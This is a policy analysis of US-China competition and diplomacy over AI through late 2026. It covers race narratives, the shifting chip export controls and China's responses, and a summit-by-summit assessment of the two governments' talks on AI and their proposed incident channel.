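During the Cold War, a false belief about who was ahead helped to produce an arms race. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States had. The American build-up went ahead anyway, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

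China's conduct supports the sceptics. A government making an all-out bid for superintelligence would probably concentrate its scarce chips in one or two projects and keep its best models secret. But dozens of Chinese developers compete for chips, and Chinese companies give away many of their best models. American conduct doesn't fit an all-out race either, since Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than before.

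Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University questions whether coming first matters as much as both sides suppose. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies how general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers changed the balance of power between countries. The countries that gained most were those that spread the technology through their whole economies over decades, which were not always those that invented it or led its most prominent industry. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States, with its many mechanical engineers, did more to spread machine production and became the leading economy. Japan led parts of the electronics industry in the 1980s, but the United States put computers to wider use.

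On this account, a six-month lead in the best model hardly matters. Training engineers and persuading ordinary businesses to change how they work would matter much more. Ding has also found that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, which would make AI Plus an attempt to fix a real weakness. A contest of this kind has no set end, and both countries can do well in it.

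China's push for AI adoption could be unsafe even without competition from the United States, because a local official who must show 70% adoption by 2027 has a reason to install systems that nobody has tested properly.

The sceptics' reading of China's published plans is well supported, but those plans are only part of the evidence. Governments don't publish everything they intend, and China's laboratories say plainly that they want AGI. Many American officials also believe there is a race, whether or not they are right about China. According to the Chinese introduction to the Center for New American Security's *Red Lines*, the July 2026 White House report on science calls China a challenger of a kind the United States did not face even in the Cold War, because the Soviet economy was so much smaller than the American one. Chinese planners have to respond to that belief, so the race may have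 become partly real even if it began as a fiction.

### Whether the goals will converge

Ding's history covers technologies, such as electric motors, that did not improve themselves, so a country that was slow to invent them had time to buy or copy them. AI may be different. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up the company's work on its next generation of models.

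If this process goes further and AI systems do most of the research that produces their successors, the difference between wanting useful AI and wanting the most powerful AI would start to disappear. At present, a Chinese factory can manage with a six-month-old model, and the German broadcaster DW describes Chinese companies as building on "good enough" technology. But if six months brought as much progress as three years do now, "good enough" technology would no longer protect a country's networks or keep its exports competitive. Officials who had never cared about superintelligence would have to care about frontier AI to meet their ordinary goals.

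China is badly placed for such a contest because automated research needs a great deal of compute. If the Chinese government saw the United States pulling away, it could pool the country's chips in a single project, press harder for limits on both countries, or do both. Nothing in AI Plus or the five-year plan indicates which it would choose.

The convergence argument is a prediction about how governments will react, and it could be wrong for several reasons. Research might still depend on slow experiments or a limited supply of chips. Chinese leaders might doubt American claims about self-improving AI, take them as a reason for caution, or recognize its significance too late to react. If they do come to see AI as a contest for superintelligence, they would probably restrict what companies publish. As late as July 2026, Moonshot was preparing to release the weights of Kimi K3 publicly, making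 them available to Americans too. A government would be unlikely to allow this if it believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would win everything.

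## Whether chip export controls help or block agreement

China's shortage of computing power results largely from American policy. The United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since both tightened and loosened the rules. Supporters think the controls give China a reason to negotiate, while critics think they make China less willing to.

### What each rule restricted

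The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. It usually requires a licence for a sale and then decides whether to grant it, so it can change policy without issuing a new list of forbidden goods.

| Date | Direction | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Tighter | Licences for the fastest AI chips, for supercomputer parts and for tools that make advanced chips |
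| October 2023 | Tighter | Closed a loophole for slightly altered chips and covered more countries |
| December 2024 | Tighter | Added high-bandwidth memory, more chipmaking tools and 140 organisations |
| January 2025 | Tighter on paper | Worldwide licences for AI chips and some model weights; BIS never enforced them |
| April 2025 | Tighter | Licences for Nvidia's H20 |
| July 2025 | Looser | H20 sales allowed again |
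| September 2025 | Tighter, then suspended | Extended restrictions to firms at least half-owned by listed companies |
| January 2026 | Looser | Case-by-case approval for Nvidia's more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | Tighter | Licences for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies |

The first rule, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* summarises, covered only chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling to China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to measure computing power alone. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that the purpose was to restrict technology that China could use to modernise its military. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has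 much less computing power but fast memory, so it is better at running models than at training them.

The December 2024 rule targeted China's ability to make its own AI chips. It restricted high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor and which few companies can make. According to *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024), the 140 additions to the blacklist were also aimed at chipmaking.

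The Trump administration reversed its policy on the H20 within three months, and in August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the chip. In December Trump allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse such sales. The conditions set out in the Federal Register capped shipments to China at half the amount of the same product bought by American customers. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

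Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import the best chips could rent them in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is about 760 H200s. That is less than 1% of the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Data centres already over the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

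The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. It requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. BIS released it on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The next day Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China despite having American approval (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

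### Smuggled chips and copied models

The November rule had domestic as well as diplomatic causes. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says the rule followed accusations that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. The department promised in 2025 to replace the worldwide licensing rule but then did nothing for about 18 months, while billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that served Chinese AI companies.

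American investigators have looked into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, since 2024 as part of an inquiry into firms suspected of diverting chips to China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which retells CNN's reporting. The Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of inventing spy stories as a pretext for restrictions (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026* (2026)).

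American policy on chip exports has been inconsistent. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. On the same day Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China.

Smuggling is weak evidence that China would cheat on an AI agreement, because Chinese buyers who evade the export controls are breaking an American law that Beijing never agreed to. It is better evidence that inspection would be difficult. If several hundred thousand chips reached China without permission, as Epoch AI estimates, an agreement that relied on counting chips would start with a large error in the count.

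Chip controls do not directly stop distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Newsroom America's *U.S. Closes Loophole on Chinese Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites a Reuters report that China is expanding its use of distillation to get around the controls.

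It is harder to say whether distillation is theft. It breaks the American companies' terms of service, but those companies trained their own models on text and pictures whose owners had not consented. Negotiators may find it more useful to ask whether copied models lose the originals' safeguards. Both governments want to keep models without safeguards away from criminals, so they could discuss this question without settling the dispute over theft.

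### How China has answered

China's most effective response has been to restrict mineral exports. It processes most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two other metals that chipmakers use. On 3 December 2024, the day after the US issued its rule on memory and chipmaking tools, China banned exports of both metals to the United States.

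In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, mainly in response to Trump's tariffs, and some Western carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks. In October, ten days after Washington extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced controls on foreign goods containing even small amounts of its rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea later that month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the subsidiaries rule until 9 November 2026, and China suspended its October measures.

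China has also discouraged its own companies from buying American chips. After Nvidia's H20 chip returned to the market in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in it. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had just said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, and the Financial Times reported that this remark had helped turn Chinese officials against the H20.

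The H200 got a similar reception. In July 2026 an American official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that very few had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing was then reportedly preparing to allow limited purchases, and analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. But each company reportedly had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By early November hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting idle in Hong Kong, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026, *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге*).

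These limits secure customers for Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which the state also funds. A national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024, and Reuters reported in 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. James found that domestic chips now lead the Chinese market. That lead is weak evidence of how many chips China can make, because its government keeps most of the competition out.

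### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the day before BIS released its rule, the United States signed a declaration on AI supply chains with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a coalition the State Department launched less than a year earlier. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the coalition had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan by the summer, so most members were not among the first to sign the declaration.

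The San Francisco Declaration treats economic security as part of national security, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The signatories promise to protect critical infrastructure, including ports, energy networks and communications, and sensitive technologies, including software, materials and know-how that would give a hostile country a military advantage or undue economic power. They also promise to depend less on single suppliers and to enforce their own protective laws more strongly, and they propose five working groups.

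凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from a Chinese news site, notes that the AI supply chain security declaration contains no common list of controlled goods and no binding limits on exports, so it doesn't oblige signatories to stop selling anything to China. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign too, though some EU members feared that the American proposals were broad enough to interfere with their own technology policy. Singapore's experience may not reassure them, because the United States named Singapore as a country with a higher-than-normal risk of diverting chips to China the day after it signed.

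Chinese officials objected to China's exclusion. In an English transcript, the foreign ministry warns against "exclusive groupings" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026)). *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that keeping China out will raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the signatories' companies of a market.

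But China's own mineral controls helped bring the group together. Jacob Helberg, the American official who convened the signing, had told a Hudson Institute audience that opponents were using dependency "as a leash", and a Chinese official could make the same complaint about chips.

### The argument over leverage

Supporters of the controls argue that they preserve the American lead, give Washington something to trade, and make China willing to talk. The evidence for the first claim is good. China has far less computing power than the United States, and the analysts Feng cites thought Beijing was letting in some H200s because Chinese companies were short of chips for training.

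The first two claims conflict, though, because Washington can't withhold the same chips to keep its lead and also sell them in return for concessions. It could trade older chips, as Trump did with the H200, and keep the newest, or it could offer not to impose a restriction it has only threatened.

The H200 episode also suggests that the chips give the United States less leverage in a negotiation than Americans assume. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but the Chinese government, which would have to make any concession in return, turned most of the chips away. It would rather put up with a shortage for a few years than depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Its decision to admit some chips in August shows that the shortage hurts, so the United States still has some leverage.

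Critics reply that the controls confirm China's suspicion that the United States is trying to contain it. The November rule applies to every company with headquarters in China, whatever it does, apart from the exemption for recommendation systems. BIS justifies this by pointing to weapons, spying and cyberattacks, to which any advanced model might contribute. But Morrison Foerster, an American law firm, describes the broader aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to computing power for both military and civilian AI, which Chinese officials could reasonably see as containment.

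China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls, so critics have a weaker case when they blame the controls for its drive towards self-sufficiency. The controls did make the effort more urgent, and they gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. As those chipmakers improve, American export licences will be worth less.

Chinese self-sufficiency in chips could also make an agreement harder to check, because sales records for American chips and features built into them can't be used to monitor data centres full of Huawei chips. The H20 dispute suggests that China would distrust such features anyway.

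### What happened after the rules changed

We would expect progress after each tightening if controls brought China to talks, and after each loosening if they blocked talks. Progress has followed both. In November 2023, a month after the second round of controls, Joe Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI, which took place in Geneva the following May. No second round of talks followed the December 2024 controls, but there had been none in the seven months before them either, and Biden was about to leave office.

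Loosening the controls has an equally mixed record. The US decision to allow H20 sales to China again in July 2025 led to no AI talks. The US approved H200 sales four months before the Beijing summit of May 2026, at which AI became a regular subject. But between that approval and the summit, both governments had seen from Anthropic's Mythos what a model could do to their software, which may have mattered more than any chip sales.

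The United States tightened restrictions before the Shenzhen summit as well. In October 2026 it ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, which China's commerce ministry called discriminatory (People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). After the November rule, the ministry said the United States was departing from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened unspecified countermeasures if it persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport that week, which Ng says he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

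Timing cannot show cause in any of these cases. Governments schedule summits months ahead, and Reuters observed that Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology just before one. A rule issued the week of a summit may therefore be a bargaining move, a response to a scandal at home, or both. There are also too few cases to separate the effect of chip controls from that of tariffs, elections and new AI models.

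China has suspended talks with the United States over Taiwan. It broke off several channels after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island in August 2022, and it halted nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales there. It has not publicly suspended AI talks over chips, so the export controls evidently don't stop the two sides from meeting. They might still prevent a more demanding agreement, such as a limit on training, but this is untested because neither government has proposed one.

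The United States has traded chip controls for things other than AI safety commitments. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the H20 was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. That autumn, the two countries jointly suspended the American subsidiaries rule and China's new mineral controls. In both cases the United States mainly gained relief from Chinese restrictions, while from the H200 it gained tariff revenue. Neither government has published a deal that exchanges access to chips for a commitment on AI safety, and the American licence conditions include no requirements for China's laboratories on testing or controlling their models.

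Such a trade would now be somewhat easier to arrange. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although the Commerce Department normally writes chip rules. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the AI talks, therefore has a role in the controls too. The rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027, nine days after the trade truce expires. But a new Congress takes office that month, and Morrison Foerster reports predictions that it will examine chip sales to China closely, so any offer to loosen the rules would face criticism at home before it reached Beijing.

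## What the official US-China talks on AI have produced

The US and Chinese governments have met despite their disputes over chips, but their officials have held only two publicly known sessions on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Their presidents have agreed at three summits since November 2023 that such talks should take place.

The table below sorts the results into four kinds. "Meeting held" means officials met but published no agreement. "Principle stated" means leaders endorsed a rule without setting up a way to apply it. "Mechanism agreed" means a promise of regular talks or a line of communication. "Mechanism working" means the promised talks recur as planned or the line can carry a message.

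| Date and place | Who took part | Agenda on AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023, Woodside | Biden and Xi | Risks of advanced AI | Mechanism agreed: government talks |
| 14 May 2024, Geneva | Diplomats and White House staff | Misuse, safety, American restrictions | Meeting held |
| 16 November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi | Nuclear weapons and military AI | Principle stated: humans decide on nuclear use |
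| 30 October 2025, Busan | Trump and Xi | Xi named AI as an area for cooperation | None |
| 14 May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi | Guardrails, criminal use of models | Mechanism agreed: government talks |
| 20 September 2026, New York | He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer | A channel for warnings | Meeting held |
| 24 September 2026, Washington | Trump and Xi | Risks, benefits and misuse | Mechanisms agreed: a dialogue and an incident channel |
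| 10 November 2026, New York | Bessent, in a speech | Model testing, human judgment, alerts | None: one side's plans |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Human control, military use | Principle stated, in versions that differ |

Nothing on the list is a mechanism working yet. The talks promised at Woodside came closest, but they met only once.

### Woodside and Geneva

When Joe Biden met Xi in Woodside, California, the two saw a need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks, according to the American readout. The Chinese readout simply listed talks on AI among several areas for cooperation, and neither government gave a date for them. The two leaders did not pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, although the South China Morning Post had reported days earlier that they would.

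The talks took six months to arrange. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side in Geneva. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a delegation that included officials from the science ministry and the internet regulator.

American officials had said beforehand that they weren't seeking a joint statement and wouldn't negotiate over their technology controls. In the meeting they raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

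Geopolitechs describes the meeting as "setting up the table", since it led to no joint project or set of rules. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reports a more positive view from Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-American Studies, who said the constructive mood was genuine. The Geneva meeting achieved what Washington had asked of it, a single exchange of views. Its main weakness was that nothing followed. When Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing in August 2024, the Chinese readout listed a second round of AI talks among upcoming meetings, but it never took place.

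*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites the stalled Geneva meeting as a reason for both countries to send senior officials with technical experts. A diplomat responsible for North America can state China's objections to export controls but probably can't explain how a Chinese laboratory tests a model.

The same summit produced a working group on illegal drugs, which met in January 2024 and again that summer. The two governments could evidently turn a summit promise into regular meetings when both wanted something from the meetings. Washington wanted a smaller supply of fentanyl ingredients, and Beijing had a concession to offer. In the AI talks, Beijing most wanted a concession on chips, which Washington had ruled out in advance.

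### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the statement on nuclear weapons in their readouts in almost the same words, so neither can easily deny it later.

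The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise about their own weapons in 2022, but China had not, so the statement changed China's public position more than America's. A month later, the US Congress wrote into its annual defence act that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

The promise binds the two governments politically, has no end date and provides for no checks. It also covers only the decision to use a weapon, not the information behind that decision. A president with ten minutes to respond to an apparent attack could rely entirely on an AI system's assessment that the missiles were real without breaking the promise, because he would still make the decision.

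A ban on AI throughout the nuclear command system would close that gap, but a commentary from CISS, Tsinghua University's security studies centre, calls a complete ban unrealistic. It argues that both sides should look for red lines that each can accept and also consider AI's possible benefits. AI might, for example, help officers recognise a false alarm.

Neither country had any obvious wish to let a machine make its nuclear decisions, so the promise they made in Lima required little of them and is weak evidence of trust. It may still be useful, because an officer who is asked to automate too much can cite it, and because it gives each side slightly less reason to prepare for the worst from the other. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results of the official talks "modest", which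 seems fair even with the Lima promise included.

### The lull of 2025

The US and China held no official AI talks in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office in January. Contact between the two governments was mostly about tariffs and rare earths. No AI talks followed Trump and Xi's meeting in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, although Xi, according to the Chinese readout, named AI as one of several promising areas for cooperation, along with infectious diseases and telephone fraud.

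Unofficial contact continued through a dialogue on the digital economy run by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR), an American non-profit. The 2025 round ended on the day of the Busan meeting. In the consensus document (NCUSCR, 2026), participants from both countries agreed that AI poses systemic risks that no country can deal with alone, and that high-level negotiations involving experts could protect each side's interests on tariffs, rare earths and American trade blacklists.

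By early 2026, prominent Chinese figures wanted the official talks to resume. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the Track 1 dialogue on AI, according to the newsletter aisafetychina, and in Munich the next month Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. The same newsletter reports that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, called AI safety a shared challenge just before Trump came to Beijing. Scholars don't speak for the government, but an article in that newspaper on the eve of a summit usually means officials are willing to discuss the subject.

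### The Beijing summit

Both governments had by then seen from Anthropic's Mythos how well a model could find flaws in software. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued before the summit that the administration was right to put AI on the agenda, since Chinese models would soon have similar abilities and anyone could misuse a model regardless of where its developer was based. It also considered scepticism about official dialogue appropriate. Semafor found that disagreement over a channel didn't follow party lines, that even supporters were wary of trusting China, and that opponents thought talking could backfire.

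The two governments described the result differently. During the summit in Beijing, Bessent promised a protocol against the misuse of models by criminals and other non-state groups. Five days later, on 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, but he didn't mention a protocol (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

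The September agreement followed Guo's version, which only required officials to meet, rather than Bessent's, which would have given them a document to write. Xinhua's list of outcomes mentions neither a protocol nor non-state groups, so the most specific idea from Beijing had either been dropped or left for the dialogue to take up later.

Experts disagreed about how fast the new dialogue should move. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted a modest exchange about hacking, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, with no negotiation and no discussion of export controls. Excluding export controls suits Washington better than Beijing, whose officials had raised them in Geneva. Asia Society expected the process to take at least one to two years and to combine technical channels with political oversight. A second commentary from Tsinghua CISS argued that both governments needed to move quickly,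 as did experts quoted in Zhu (2026), *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*.

### New York and Washington in September

Four months after the Beijing summit, He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer discussed AI during a day of trade talks in New York. Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reported that they talked about creating a communication channel. According to Stan, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

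Xi and Trump then met for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office on 24 September. Hours earlier, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China wanted the same, and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail. But according to the Chinese readout, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should learn from each other's strengths and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and Trump said that AI concerned the future of humanity and called for more cooperation.

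Trump may have said both things, since a host is usually more accommodating in private. The White House had not published its own readout by the next morning, so for a time China's summary was the only official account of what Trump had said.

Later that day the White House issued its list of outcomes, and Xinhua published China's on 26 September. Their passages on AI compare as follows:

| Point | White House | Xinhua |
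|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |
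| Who attends, and who answers a warning | Not stated | Not stated |

Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which implies that they counted the New York session as the first. China's commerce ministry also counted it that way when it spoke of a first dialogue under the trade mechanism. The sentence therefore promised a second meeting, although the two governments' wording differs on whether the talks formally existed.

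The two deadlines differ slightly, since a session in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Without another session by 30 November, the two sides would have missed both.

The names matter less than they seem to for now, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but they could cause trouble in an emergency. If an ordinary chatbot helped someone attack a power grid, an official who did not want to report it could say that the chatbot was not "super intelligence" in any normal sense. Defining what counts as an incident would prevent this. The American proposal in New York had limited the channel to threats to national security. The published texts leave out even that limit, so the channel could be meant for anything from a rogue military system to a failure at a bank.

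Xi's proposal to jointly prevent misuse is also missing from the list. The two sides agreed to exchange views, a weaker commitment than Xi had proposed two days earlier.

China's list ends with a separate promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The passage doesn't mention AI, but a military channel would matter if an autonomous ship or drone caused a clash. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, who thought the emphasis on working-level contact could help the stability between the two presidents last longer.

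### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, nine days before the Shenzhen meeting. He said the talks were meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, ChinaTechNews.com reported. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

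Testing before release is a much more specific topic than "risks and benefits". An exchange about it would tell each government whether the other checks models for danger and what it looks for. But Bessent was describing an American expectation. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), an account of the speech for Chinese and foreign readers, mentions shared risks and misunderstandings but not model testing.

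Accounts of the speech also differ on how far the dialogue had progressed. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying that "we have begun that important work" by establishing a dialogue. Shi and Liu, who write for Xinhua, say that the two countries are "currently establishing" one. Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish the incident channel, so it was evidently not yet operating then.

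### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November. The Chinese account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The most detailed American accounts of what they said about AI are the television interviews that Trump gave to NBC that day and Bessent gave to CNBC the next day.

| Point | Chinese readout | American interviews, as reported |
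|---|---|---|
| Human control | Xi said that AI must always remain under it | Bessent reported an agreement about military decisions |
| Military AI | Not mentioned | Bessent: no autonomy for major military actions |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Not mentioned | Trump: good to have |
| Cooperation on "super intelligence" | Trump called for it | Trump: both leaders have a strong interest |
| The dialogue and the incident channel | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

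The claim about guardrails comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's article. Its headline goes further than the remarks it quotes, in which Trump describes agreement only about being interested in the technology. He said that he and Xi "agreed that we both have a strong interest" in it, and then that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails". He added that they "didn't get into the definition".

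Better sources don't confirm an agreement on guardrails. Xinhua doesn't mention them, and the Reuters report of Bessent's interview, carried by AsiaOne, includes only an undefined reference to "other safeguards". Bessent was listing the trip's major achievements, so he had good reason to mention such a deal. At most, the evidence shows that Trump spoke favourably of minimal guardrails after the meeting, without saying what they would be. That is still notable, because in September he had been reluctant to add any.

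The military agreement is better sourced, because a cabinet member described it on the record, but he described it in three different ways in one interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target. The last would cover almost nothing, because governments already start major operations deliberately, and a general who approved an invasion could then leave thousands of individual strikes to machines. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

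Xi's statement that AI must always remain under human control is compatible with all three versions but doesn't confirm any of them. He had said much the same in Washington in September, and Xinhua attributed it to him alone both times. In Lima, by contrast, both governments published the same principle as a shared one. If the two presidents did agree on military AI in Shenzhen, China could easily have said so in its readout. Chinese officials may have left it out because they wanted to settle the wording first, or because they understood the conversation differently.

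### Whether the November exchange took place

No public report or official statement found as of 5 December shows that the dialogue has held a session. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, which suggests officials planned to use the summit for it. But the Chinese readout doesn't mention the dialogue, and Bessent didn't claim on 20 November that a session had taken place.

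Most likely, the promised session was delayed or the two governments let the summit replace it. Governments usually publicise a meeting they have promised, and both had announced the talks in New York within days. The two sides may still have met their deadline, though. Officials who had travelled to Shenzhen could have met quietly, and either government could argue that the presidents' own conversation about AI was the promised exchange.

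### Slow trust-building or repeated promises

People who see the record as slow progress can point to several changes since 2023. Both governments have raised the rank of the officials who lead their delegations, China from the head of a foreign ministry department to a vice-premier and the United States from White House staff to a cabinet secretary. The subjects have become more specific, with the nuclear statement in 2024 and the incident channel in 2026. The talks have also continued through a change of president in Washington, even though Trump is hostile to most international rules on AI.

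New bodies often take months to start work. In Beijing in May, the two countries agreed on a Board of Trade, which works on tariff cuts. The White House said it went into operation in September, and BigGo Finance dates its first meeting to 13 November. The AI talks had their first session sooner than that. Asia Society estimates that results take one to two years or more, so by that measure it is too early to expect any.

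The rest of the history supports the sceptics. Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to hold government talks on AI. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold them, and in September they agreed to establish them, but in November Xinhua's reporters still described them as being set up. Each announcement counted as an outcome of a summit or a visit, although it mostly repeated an earlier one. The two governments have held two sessions in three years, and the second took place on the same day as discussions about tariffs.

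The two governments don't appear to be building on their earlier results. Xinhua's eight points of September mention that the countries were allies in the Second World War, but don't mention Geneva or Lima. In the reports of his CNBC interview, Bessent doesn't connect the Shenzhen understanding with the Lima statement, its obvious precedent. The change of administration explains some of this, since Trump's officials have little wish to credit Biden. It also shows how easily a new president can set the process back to the beginning.

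The incident channel is the best test of the talks, because a working line is hard to fake. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement on 20 June 1963 and had the line in service ten weeks later, on 30 August. Ten weeks after the September summit, neither the United States nor China had announced that their AI channel was open. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 1963 agreement came with an annex on cable routes and equipment, and its negotiators didn't have to decide what counted as a nuclear crisis. But the United States and China still have to settle the technical details of their channel and decide what counts as an AI incident.

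The dialogue so far looks more like repeated promises to talk than slow progress. The Lima statement is a small exception, and the incident channel could become a larger one. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they name the people who will answer a warning, or publish a definition of an incident, the case that the talks are making slow progress will be much stronger. Another agreement to establish a dialogue would be the fourth in just over three years.

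## How the two countries have signed and voted in multilateral forums

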